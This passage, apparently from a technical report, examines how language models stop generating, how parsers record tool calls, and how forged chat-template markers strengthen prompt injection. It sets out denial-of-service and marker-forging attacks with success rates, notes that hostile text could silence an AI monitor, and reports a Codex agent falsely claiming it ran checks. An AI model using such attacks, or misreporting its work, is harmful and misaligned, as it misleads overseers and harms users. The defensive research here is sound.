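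A positive chance of stopping at every step does not guarantee this. Suppose hₜ = 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. Each factor in the product is then

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t(t + 2) / (t + 1)²

Most terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, leaving

S(n) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

This is 0.75 after one step and 0.545 after ten, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows. Half of all replies would never end.

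Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if its output is finite with probability 1. They prove that this holds exactly when hₜ equals 1 at some step or

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … = ∞

Here hₜ is an average over all the texts that could have reached step t. The sum grows by 0.01 per step without limit in the first example and never exceeds 0.645 in the second.

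Even a tight model can write extremely long replies. Du and colleagues construct a small network with hₜ = 1/(t + 1), which gives S(n) = 1/(n + 1). Every reply ends, but the average length is infinite because a few replies are so long.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that any transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that it eventually stops with probability 1. Its internal vectors stay within a fixed range however long the text gets, which limits how far the stop token's score can fall below the others. The stop token's probability therefore never drops below some positive floor.

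That floor can be too low to matter in practice. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, if every other token could score 20 points above the stop token, the floor would be about 10⁻¹⁴ and the average reply could run to 100 trillion tokens. The theorem also assumes that the sampler can pick every token, but many samplers exclude some.

### Samplers that never pick the stop token

If a model gives one word a probability of 0.50, another word 0.48 and the stop token 0.02 at every step, sampling from the full distribution ends the reply after 50 tokens on average. Greedy decoding picks the first word forever. Top-k sampling with k = 2 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 both choose randomly between the two words and never stop.

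In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that any decoding method that discards at least one token at every step can keep a model from ever stopping. Their proof constructs a model that is certain to stop under full sampling but always ranks the stop token last, so the restricted method discards that token at every step and the model never stops.

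The proof shows only that such models exist, so the researchers also tested trained ones. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages from their first ten tokens. With greedy decoding, 37.91 percent of the continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. In two older kinds of network, about 12 and 1.5 percent of greedy continuations ran past 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. When the researchers sampled from those networks' full distributions instead, every continuation ended within that limit. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and was not a chat model, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

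Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. The simpler one always keeps the stop token among the candidates in top-k and top-p sampling, so the token is at least as likely as under full sampling. This would fix both samplers in the example above, but not greedy decoding.

The other remedy changes the model so that its stop probability rises at every step, with

1 − hₜ ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ

For GPT-2, the researchers set ε to 0.0025. The probability of the stop token must then exceed one half by about step 277, so even greedy decoding selects it by that point. The share of unfinished continuations fell from 37.91 percent to zero, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. A model that writes long reasoning would need a far smaller ε, because this one limits greedy decoding to replies of about 277 tokens.

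### Several tokens that can end a reply

A format can have several stop tokens with different meanings, such as *return* (the answer is finished) and *call* (run a tool) in gpt-oss. The *end* token doesn't stop generation, because the model may still have to write its answer after its reasoning. The serving software reads its list of stop tokens from a configuration file. If a stop token is missing from the list, the model keeps writing after it.

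Users of gpt-oss have disagreed about whether *call* belongs on that list. The list originally contained only *return* and an id that also serves as padding. *Configure … as an EOS token*, by dkundel-openai and Cuenca, added *call*. In October 2025, a user complained on OpenAI's Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-120b that this had broken parallel tool calls. When the user asked for the weather in San Francisco and Japan, the model's reasoning included a plan for two calls, but the response contained only the one for San Francisco. Both calls had worked with the earlier file.

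Removing *call* from the list brought parallel calls back, but the model could then keep writing after its requests. In one transcript, it requested two calculations of a wire's resistance and then began explaining the answer, although no tool had run. Another user, testing the change on a function-calling benchmark, frequently got errors for exceeding the context window, the maximum length of text the model can handle, and suspected endless tool calls or invented content. One reason for the difficulty is that *call* ends a single request, and users could not find a token that ends a series of them.

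OpenAI's format guide supports stopping at *call*, which is also safer because a model that keeps generating can write its own text where the tool's result should be. The model can still make a second call after receiving the first result, because the template keeps the reasoning that planned both calls. Stopping this way adds a round trip for each tool.

Both lists are still in circulation. witflag's *generation_config.json*, copied from OpenAI's repository in February 2026, includes *call*, but RocioLiu's, uploaded a month later for another model of the gpt-oss type, does not. The same tokens could therefore end a reply on one server but not on another.

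### Repetition loops

A model caught in a loop writes nearly the same passage over and over, and each repetition can make the next one more likely. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for loops by giving Llama-2-7b-chat prompts of random tokens, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,000 tokens. With eight tokens per prompt, they needed about 390 prompts on average to get a reply that reached the limit. All the replies that reached the limit were repetitive, often with small variations. One repeatedly explained how to create a database table, changing only the table's name.

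This is not an estimate for ordinary use. When asked for a long story, the same model stopped after about 400 tokens. But an automated search found 2,388 prompts that caused loops across eight models, including newer models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

A damaged model can loop often even on sensible prompts, as happened with the pruned DeepSeek model described earlier. Faults in a hosted service may look similar from outside. In *GPT-OSS is currently broken*, a thread on the hosting company Groq's forum, a user reported that for about eight hours many gpt-oss requests had timed out or returned only line breaks up to the token limit. A simple test request worked normally, and the thread doesn't establish the cause or how often requests failed.

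Yu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognize loops from a model's activations while it writes. Across six open models, it was right 95.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of normal replies. If one in 1,000 replies looped, that would mean about 26 false alarms for every real loop, even if the classifier caught every loop. An alarm could still usefully trigger a second check, such as comparing the newest text with earlier text, but ending replies on an alarm alone would cut off many good answers.

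### Replies that hit the length limit

With a limit of N tokens, the share of replies that get cut off is S(N), and the average number of tokens generated is

1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N − 1)

If the chance of stopping is 0.01 at every step, a limit of 200 tokens cuts off 13 percent of replies and lowers the average length from 100 to 87. A low limit therefore saves few tokens on ordinary replies and damages many of them. It is mainly useful for stopping the rare reply that would otherwise run on.

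The effect of reaching the output limit depends on what the model was writing. If it was still reasoning, the user may get no answer. If it was writing a tool request, the arguments will be incomplete and the software may be unable to read them. A cutoff in the final answer is the easiest to miss, because it may come after a complete sentence. For example, if the limit interrupts a code review just after a sentence saying the first file has no problems, the stored text could look like a complete review that found no problems.

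The raw token ids show that the reply was cut off, since the last one is not a stop token. Serving software usually also records why generation stopped, which was "tool_calls" for the weather request above. A log that keeps only the text of the reply omits both the token ids and the stop reason.

### Writing the user's next message

If nothing stops generation at the end of the model's turn, the model may go on to write the user's next message, because that is what normally comes next in a chat transcript.

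In gpt-oss, the model opens new messages itself, so it can write a false user message. The software can't prevent this by stopping at every *end*, because it would then stop after the reasoning, before the answer.

Careless fine-tuning could cause this failure. OpenAI recommends that training examples finish with *return*, but its stored conversations finish each reply with *end*. A developer who trained a model on unaltered stored conversations would teach it to finish its answers with a token that doesn't stop generation. The gpt-oss transcript about the wire shows a related failure, in which the model kept writing after its request, into the place reserved for the tool's result. This single example doesn't show how often the failure happens. As a safeguard, the serving software could end generation whenever the model opens a message under any role other than the assistant's.

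### Inputs that change when a model stops

Attackers can try to keep a model writing to run up costs or slow a service down for other users. Simply asking for a very long reply worked poorly in 2024. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave seven models 125 requests for long outputs, such as repeating a word up to 16,000 times. The models' average replies stayed under 2,000 tokens, and some models refused.

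Gao and colleagues suspected that the models rarely wrote replies longer than those in their fine-tuning examples. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained a very long repetition. Its average reply to requests to repeat something grew from 489 tokens to the maximum of 16,384. Replies to ordinary questions stayed about the same in length and quality, so routine tests would not have revealed the change.

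An attacker who has a model's weights can use an automated search to find an input that keeps the model from stopping normally, without changing the weights. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7b-chat in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*. The model's replies normally averaged 128 tokens, with a maximum of 178 across 50 replies, but under attack they averaged 6,019. The replies turned into gibberish, and the researchers note that a stricter length limit would have contained the problem.

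Other inputs often made the model write its stop token immediately, whatever instruction came before them. If a monitor is a language model, hostile text in the material it reads might make it stop before giving a verdict. The software around it should therefore treat an empty verdict as a failed check rather than an all-clear.

In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take speech as input and answer in speech. They altered recordings by amounts meant to be too small to hear, and counted an attack as successful if the reply reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The success rate was 87 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 84 percent for one with 8 billion. The average reply grew from 198 to 942 tokens for the smaller model and from 214 to 920 for the larger one, and much of the extra output was silence. Random noise had almost no effect.

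These attacks also required full access to the model, so the success rates don't apply to hosted models whose weights are not public. The length limit was effective here too, keeping the average increase below a factor of five.

### Raising the chance of stopping

A fixed length limit treats every user alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, describe a defence that is stricter with suspicious users. The system gives each user a reputation score R, which starts at R₀ and falls when the user's requests consume resources in the way attacks do. The score determines a soft limit on reply length:

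L = L_min + (R / R₀)(L_max − L_min)

L_min is twice the average reply length, and L_max was 4,096 tokens in the experiments. If replies average 300 tokens, a user with half the starting score gets a soft limit of 600 + 0.5 × 3,496 = 2,348 tokens. Once a reply passes that limit, the system raises the stop token's score.

A fixed bonus would not be enough. Adding 5 to the score turns a stop probability of 0.0001 into about 0.015, which cuts the expected remaining length from 10,000 tokens to 68. But if a loop has pushed the probability down to one in ten billion, the same bonus raises it only to about one in 67 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore make the adjustment depend on how repetitive the text is and how far the stop token has fallen behind:

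z′ = d(η − 1/(n − L)) × (z + γc)

Here z is the stop token's original score, n is the current length, and c is how often the most frequent token has appeared since the soft limit. The term d is the average gap so far between the highest score and the stop token's score, and η and γ are settings. Multiplying is questionable because scores can be negative. If z + γc is below zero, a multiplier above 1 makes stopping less likely. A purely additive bonus would avoid this.

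The defence still worked well in tests. Disabling the score adjustment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made a mix of normal and hostile requests take 2.3 to 2.6 times as long to process, depending on the attack.

The drawbacks are harder to determine because Zhang and colleagues measured them for the whole system, which also changes the order in which it serves users. With no attack under way, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 40 percent fewer requests in a given time than with a simple queue. Four of the other five models completed more. On 300 test questions per model, accuracy fell by four percentage points for two models and rose by ten for a third. The researchers attribute these changes to random sampling, but a test this small can't rule out a real loss of a few points.

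Raising the stop token's score to end a reply also makes the logs harder to interpret. A reply that hits a hard limit has no stop token, so readers can see that it was cut off. A reply that ends because the server raised the score does have one, so it looks finished even if the answer is incomplete. Readers can distinguish it from a reply that ended without intervention only if the server records when it intervened.

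## How parsers turn tokens into recorded actions

A tool runs only if the parser recognizes the model's request for it. The parser also determines which text is logged as reasoning and which as the reply. If the model writes in a format the parser doesn't expect, the log can show no tool use even though the model requested a tool in most of its replies.

### Sorting tokens into fields

For each reply, vLLM's parser interface returns the reasoning, the reply text and a list of tool calls. With a model that uses think tags, a typical parser handles a finished output in four steps:

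1. It determines whether the output starts inside the reasoning span, since the template may already have written the opening tag.
2. It puts everything before the end-of-thinking token into the reasoning field.
3. It searches the rest for the marker that opens a tool call and converts the name and arguments into a structured request.
4. It puts the remaining text into the reply field. If vLLM's parser recognizes no call, it returns an empty list and leaves all this text in the reply.

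Parsers differ in how they decide whether a model's output starts with reasoning. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* lists some that treat text as reasoning from the first token and others that wait for an opening tag in the output. The first kind could misfile a direct answer as reasoning if it has no closing tag, and the second could miss reasoning whose opening tag was in the prompt. Modular's serving software instead predicts from the prompt's token ids whether the model will start by reasoning.

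Streaming makes parsing harder because the server sends the reply in small pieces, called deltas, while the model is still writing. The parser has to classify each piece before it has seen the rest. vllm-mlx, another serving program, tracks three phases: before thinking, thinking and content. It changes phase when a tag is complete, even if the tag's characters arrived in separate deltas. A "<" at the end of a piece could start a tool-call tag or be part of a comparison such as "x < 5". vllm-mlx's *parsing and structured output* explains that a tool parser can hold back partial markup until it can distinguish the two.

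Parsing matters most when the model can choose whether to call a tool. According to vLLM's documentation, the server constrains the arguments to their schema when a call is mandatory. Under the "auto" setting, which leaves the choice to the model, the model writes freely and the parser extracts any calls from the raw text. Operators set the parser and the chat template separately, so the two may not match.

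### Calls that never reach the record

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied what happens when they do. Let Y be the text the model writes. C(Y) is 1 if that text contains an intended tool call, and P(Y) is the structured call that the parser returns. A call is masked when

C(Y) = 1 and P(Y) = ∅

This has nothing to do with the masks that restrict a sampler. A masked call is present in the output and absent from the record. If the parser never invents calls, then

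recorded call rate = share of outputs with a call × share of those calls that the parser accepts

A recorded rate of zero can therefore mean that the model made no calls or that the parser accepted none.

Wang and Sang tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. They first used the "Hermes" parser, which vLLM recommends for the Qwen2.5 family and which looks for JSON inside tool-call tags. They then switched to an adapter for the Coder model, with a different template and parser, and kept the weights, test cases and sampling settings the same. The score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on single-turn tasks and from 0.00 to 0.19 on multi-turn tasks.

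Under the Hermes configuration, 166 of 200 first replies contained a JSON call to one of the offered tools, but the server reported success and returned an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had not called a tool. A simple extractor with no access to the answers later recovered 97 calls from the 100 stored single-turn replies. The benchmark's own checker accepted 92 of them, so replies that had scored zero could have scored 0.92.

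Replacing only one part of the configuration didn't help. The table shows how many of the 200 first replies produced a recorded call.

| Parser | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated | 0 | 196 |

With the documented template, the model usually put its JSON in an ordinary code block, without the tags that either parser required. The dedicated template includes examples in the format its own parser expects, which the Hermes parser doesn't accept. A developer who changed only the template or only the parser would have seen no improvement and might have blamed the model.

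Neither parser was malfunctioning. Wang and Sang replayed vLLM's parsing rules on 4,254 stored first replies from all their experiments and found no call that the server should have accepted but hadn't. They call the problem a contract mismatch. A user had already reported this mismatch to vLLM, and the study adds a measurement of its effects.

On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the same switch of adapter raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636 across 115 tasks. The number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

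### More capable models, same empty log

The mismatch hid more tool calls as models got larger. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a tool for testing code. With the Hermes parser, the server recorded no calls at any size, so someone reading only its log would have concluded that none of the models used tools. The number of replies with unrecorded call-like text rose from 0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4, 21, 36 and then 80 at 32 billion. Human reviewers found that about 90 percent of the outputs flagged this way were real calls, which would reduce the 80 to about 72.

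As a control, the researchers tested four Qwen3 models, up to 8 billion parameters, whose format matches the Hermes parser. The server recorded 86, 44, 70 and 97 calls per 100 problems, and only 0 to 2 replies per model contained an unrecorded call. These models differ from the Coder models in family as well as format, so Qwen2.5-Instruct, which is from the same family as the Coder models and uses the same parser, is a closer comparison. Its recorded calls rose with model size, from 1 to 88 per 100 problems. Advice for a whole family can suit one of its models and fail completely for another.

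For the smallest Coder model, the recorded count of zero was accurate, because the model hadn't attempted any calls. Telling it that it must use the tool left the count at zero and reduced the number of problems it solved from 31 to 15. If a model seems reluctant only because the parser misses its calls, a stronger instruction can't fix the parser.

### Training with a broken parser

A parser also affects what a model encounters during reinforcement learning. Wang and Sang trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Coder model for 150 steps on programming problems, with a tool that ran tests on the code. The two runs differed only in the parser in verl, the training software.

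| Parser | Outputs with call-like text | Tool executions | Held-out problems solved, of 542 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 8,689 | 10 | 430 |
| Repaired | 17,608 | 16,844 | 427 |

With the Hermes parser, the model kept requesting tests but almost never got a result. Fixing the parser gave it thousands of results but no measurable gain in skill. Before training, the model had solved 430 of the held-out problems in an evaluation where software ran the tests automatically. In a second evaluation, where the models had to call the tool themselves, both trained copies solved 248 problems and the untrained model solved 239.

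This doesn't show that tool feedback is useless for training. The researchers ran each condition once, briefly, and trained only a small set of added weights. The second comparison doesn't rule out a difference of about 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

Two details of Verl make this fault easy to miss. It has its own list of parsers, so installing a better parser on the vLLM server doesn't change training. It also reports a metric whose name ends in "tool_calls", but that metric measures the seconds spent on tools, not the number of calls.

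### A strict schema changes the output itself

Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem with the same programming tasks. In 23 of 100, it called the function it was supposed to write, such as a password-strength checker, instead of the testing tool. The parser recorded these calls correctly, but the environment couldn't run them.

The model still made 22 wrong calls with a more detailed tool description, and the same number with Llama's official template. Asking it to reason first raised the number to 59. Adding a strict schema to the official template reduced wrong calls from 22 to 0. Valid executions rose from 73 to 97, and solved problems from 44 to 61.

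A strict schema changes what the model writes, unlike a new parser, which changes only how software interprets existing text. With the schema on, the sampler can't select the wrong tool name, so correct names in the log are no evidence that the model has stopped confusing the tool with the task.

### Collapsed boundaries in gpt-oss

Sometimes the tokens themselves are in the wrong place. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model solved 42 percent, while OpenAI had reported 62 percent. Some of its tool calls arrived with no arguments, and others had corrupted names, such as "shell" followed by the channel marker and the word "commentary".

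In a well-formed Harmony request, special tokens separate the tool's name from the arguments. In the corrupted requests, a boundary token was missing or an extra channel token followed the name, and the parser joined the name to the text that followed. The agent software then rejected the request because no tool had the resulting name.

One such error changed the course of a task. The model tried to read part of a file, and the software rejected the corrupted name. The model treated this as its own mistake and retried on the analysis channel, but the software didn't run the request. The model then stopped trying to read those lines and searched the code instead. Gupta and colleagues say the retry failed because it was on the analysis channel. That explanation is incomplete, because the search request was also on that channel and did run.

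The corruption also persists in the conversation history, because the server converts each reply to JSON and rebuilds the next prompt from it. A channel marker that has leaked into a tool's name returns in that prompt as ordinary tokens with the same spelling, not as the reserved id.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the misplaced tokens to sampling at a high temperature (1.0). But when they ran the same agent on a corrected build of vLLM, the parse errors fell to zero, and they conclude that the server's handling of Harmony was at fault, not the model's weights. These explanations are hard to reconcile unless the old server mishandled sequences that the new one can interpret or recover from. The practical fix was to return an explicit error for a corrupted reply, so that the agent retried before the error entered its history. The score rose to 64.64 percent.

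High temperature can't explain every case. In the LangChain forum thread *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a user had set the temperature to 0, yet after several successful calls the model wrote a request on the analysis channel. The software treated the raw text as the final answer and ended the run. The user blamed LangChain for not handling such requests, while another user insisted that the model was at fault. Both could be partly right, since the model used an unexpected channel and the software failed to recognize an otherwise readable request.

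*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes an agent that avoids the conversion to JSON by reading and writing Harmony tokens directly. The agent checks each reply for problems such as a missing channel, two final answers, or a final answer alongside a tool call, and can retry up to ten times. With this agent and tools like those in its training, gpt-oss-20b rarely broke the format, though Mavrin gives no count. It solved 60.4 percent of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 60.7. Mavrin changed both the format and the tools, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

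An unknown tool name can come from the model rather than from a parsing error. In public logs, gpt-oss-120b called "apply_patch" 860 times although the developer hadn't defined it. Mavrin concludes that the model had learned to use this tool in training, and the failures disappeared once the tool was available. The agent software also affects what the log shows. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found that the same wrong name can crash LangChain or OpenAI's Codex, while Gemini-CLI and CrewAI return an error message that the model can read.

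### Parsers that mishandle usable output

The clearest parser faults come from Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models. Laguna's template keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation. Poolside streamed replies through a vLLM parser written for DeepSeek-V3. To decide whether the current reasoning was over, the parser searched the entire prompt for an end-of-thinking token. From the second turn on, it could find one from an earlier turn and treat new reasoning as part of the reply. A template that removed old reasoning along with its tags would not have triggered this bug. Poolside's replacement parser searches only the current turn.

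The parsers also assumed that every delta contained exactly one token. Some servers send several tokens in one delta, for example with speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts tokens for the main model to check. If a delta contained a boundary token and some text after it, the parser silently dropped the text. Poolside notes that the result looked exactly like a model misusing its special tokens. The server could also merge deltas when it produced them faster than the receiving software could read them, so the same output might lose text on one occasion but not on another.

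In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes similar trouble with Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The first attempt with vLLM produced 218. The developer found three causes:

- vLLM left out the generation prompt, because the model's tokenizer files didn't explicitly declare the setting that adds it. This caused most of the failures, because the model continued in plain text.
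- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the list's written form into the prompt.
- The parser expected call ids such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and discarded the whole call.

The model partly caused the last fault by writing a short id that broke Kimi's specification, but the tool's name was still readable. The model tended to write such ids when the history contained calls in another system's format. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming old ids before the model reads them.

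After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed validation. Some of them named a tool that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this error with constrained decoding.

### Tracing a fault from the logs

The table sorts these cases by where the fault lay. "Ordinary log" means the parsed fields and the stop reason, but not the prompt or the raw output.

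| Fault | Case | Ordinary log | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama calls the function it should write | Unexpected tool name | Compare with the tools on offer |
| Model, or sampling and server | gpt-oss boundaries collapse | Empty arguments or a marker in a name | Search calls for both |
| Model and agent software | gpt-oss calls a tool on the analysis channel | Raw markers in the final answer | Search replies for markers |
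| Template and server | Kimi K2 gets no generation prompt | Ordinary replies, few calls | Inspect the finished prompt |
| Template and parser | Qwen2.5-Coder's formats don't match | No calls | Search the raw output for calls |
| Parser | Laguna's old end-of-thinking token | Reasoning in the reply | Compare the fields with the token ids |
| Parser | Laguna's merged deltas | Missing text | Compare the fields with the token ids |
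| Parser, after a nonstandard id | Kimi K2's call disappears | No call | Search the raw output for calls |

Faults that leave strange text in a field are easy to search for. Missing calls are harder to notice because the log looks normal. In the first Kimi K2 test, the problem was visible only in the totals, not in any single reply: 3,705 replies ended with the ordinary stop reason, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. Server errors are a more direct warning, but of the four model families whose faults Wang and Sang compared, only Mistral's faults caused any. Its model repeated the tool-call token and the server rejected the request, though not every time.

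Gupta and colleagues found the gpt-oss problem through the server's cache, which stores completed work on earlier parts of a conversation. In a long session, the server should reuse most of that work at each turn, but the reuse rate sometimes fell to zero. This suggested that the rebuilt prompt no longer matched what the model had written. A cache can also lose data for other reasons, so a drop in reuse only identifies replies worth inspecting.

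Poolside uses a stricter check in training. After every step, its software rebuilds the conversation with the production template and verifies that the text exactly matches the stored output. Even a missing line break fails the check.

Wang and Sang recommend keeping separate counts of outputs with call-like text, accepted calls, executions and returned results, and recording the versions of the template and parser. They also provide a short test to run before an evaluation, which sends a request that should lead to a tool call, checks the name and arguments, and repeats the request with a call required. Success only when a call is required doesn't show that the parser works under "auto", because a required call may follow a different path through the server.

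A log may also show no call because the model never made one. In one Codex bug report, an agent falsely claimed to have run checks with a browser's developer tools. The user had never given it access to them, and the software correctly had no record of a call. Telling this apart from a masked call requires checking the raw output for an actual request, not just a description of one.

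## Input text that imitates special tokens

Web pages, logs and code files sometimes contain the written form of a special token. When software puts such text into a prompt, the tokenizer may either convert it to the token's reserved id, as if the chat template had written it, or split it into ordinary tokens. The two versions look identical in a log, but a model can react to them very differently.

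### One string, two encodings

Qwen3's tokenizer can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a message as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* points out that the request, the served text and the audit log contain the same string either way. Only the token ids differ, and they depend on how the operator has set up the tokenizer.

Tokenizers for open models usually keep a table of special strings. Before splitting text into ordinary tokens, they search it for those strings and replace each one with its reserved id. The chat template relies on this step because it writes its own markers as text. But the tokenizer normally processes the whole prompt this way, so it also converts markers inside a user's message or a web page. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 popular chat tokenizers and found that all of them did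 this by default.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, can be set to raise an error when it finds a marker, encode the marker as ordinary text, or convert it to the special token, according to the documentation of MaxText, which uses the library. Willison (2024) warned that many programs failed to encode markers in untrusted text as ordinary tokens.

### Harmless text that quotes a marker

Text that imitates special tokens can cause problems even when nobody intends an attack. A developer might ask a model to summarize a guide to chat templates, or to find an error in a log that contains a stored prompt. If the tokenizer converts the quoted markers into special tokens, the model receives message boundaries in the middle of the document.

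Yang and colleagues tested five models on 200 tasks in which the model had to copy a block of text containing some of its own markers, name the first marker, count the markers or redact them. On average, the models got 8.5 percent right with standard tokenization and 59.9 percent right when the markers were encoded as ordinary tokens. One reason for the lower score is that copying a marker exactly can mean writing a reserved id that ends the reply.

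Filtering the text first was less successful. Deleting the markers gave 2.2 percent, replacing them with a placeholder gave 23 percent, and swapping in similar-looking characters gave 24.1 percent. The placeholder did best on redaction, where the exact text of the marker doesn't matter.

The researchers wrote these blocks for the test, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* examined 562 ordinary tool outputs from two agent benchmarks and found none that would be encoded differently if the tokenizer stopped converting markers. An assistant that works on AI software code would presumably encounter such outputs much more often.

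Quoted markers can also crash a server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a fault in how vLLM handles images and video. If a text-only prompt spelled out the placeholder for an image, vLLM looked for image data that didn't exist, and the worker process could crash. Rapid7 lists the fault as affecting versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. A document explaining the format could presumably have caused the same error.

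### Experiments with identical text

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or a tool result. Imitating the chat template makes these attacks stronger, but the added strength could come from the forged marker's text or from its reserved id, if it has one. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* separates the two by keeping the text fixed and changing only the ids.

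The experiment uses InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a simulated tool result contains an instruction to call a tool the user didn't ask for. In direct-harm cases the tool does something harmful, and in data-stealing cases it sends out the user's data. The researchers placed each instruction in a forged system message and prepared four versions:

- Reserved: the forged markers keep their reserved ids.
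- Split: the same markers are ordinary tokens.
- Matched: the markers keep their reserved ids, but some ordinary words in the tool result are broken into smaller pieces, so that the prompt has exactly as many tokens as in Split.
- Plaintext: the message has role labels in plain words and no markers.

The first three versions contain exactly the same characters. Matched is a control for length, because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a different token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The value of the reserved ids to the attacker is

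Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of cases in which the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. The table gives ASR in percent and the gap Δ in percentage points, with 400 cases per row.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
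| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, removing the reserved ids cut attack success by 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens alone changed it by less than 2 points. In a later run that broke up words right next to the markers instead of further away, each of these large gaps was above 40 points. That run covered the whole benchmark except Seed-OSS's data-stealing cases. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers were even less effective than plain words.

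Qwen3-8B was more sensitive to the markers' text than the other models were. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker lowered its direct-harm success rate by 39 points, but changed the rates of the other models by less than 10. The 8-point gap in the table is not a fixed property of Qwen3-8B, because the gap also varied with the forged message. Two alternative messages gave gaps of about 0 and 19 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 55 and 62 on Llama.

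Turning off Qwen3-8B's thinking widened its direct-harm gap to 50 points. Success with reserved ids rose slightly, while success with split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent, mostly because the model stopped calling any tool. Qwen3-8B can apparently tell from the text that a new message has begun, but often only by reasoning. The tokenizer's treatment of markers may therefore matter much more when a developer turns thinking off for speed.

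The effect was smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete tasks that counts an attack only if it achieves its goal. Across 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. Attacks on whole tasks succeed less often to begin with, so their success rate can't fall as far. On banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 22.5 to 6.7 percent.

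### Replacing the marker's vector

A reserved id affects the model only through the learned vector it selects. To test that vector, the researchers kept the Reserved token sequence and replaced only the input vector at each marker, so length and position did not change. They used three substitutes: the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces, the vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker's own, and the vector of a different reserved token. The table shows attack success on 510 direct-harm cases.

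| Input at the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reserved vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of the ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| Marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The attack on Llama worked nearly as well with the vector of an unrelated reserved token or a nearby ordinary token as with that of the exact reserved token. The average of the pieces' vectors did not work nearly as well, so not just any vector in that position is enough. The Qwen3-8B results suggest something similar for reserved tokens, but all five conditions are within 10 points of each other.

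The preference for reserved markers appears to come from fine-tuning. A comparison of three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models forced the start of a tool call and measured the score of the attacker's tool minus the score of the user's tool. In every pair, reserved ids favoured the attacker's tool more after tuning than before. For Qwen3-8B, the effect of the ids on this difference rose from −0.46 to +0.68, a shift of 1.14 that multiplies the odds of choosing the attacker's tool by about 3.

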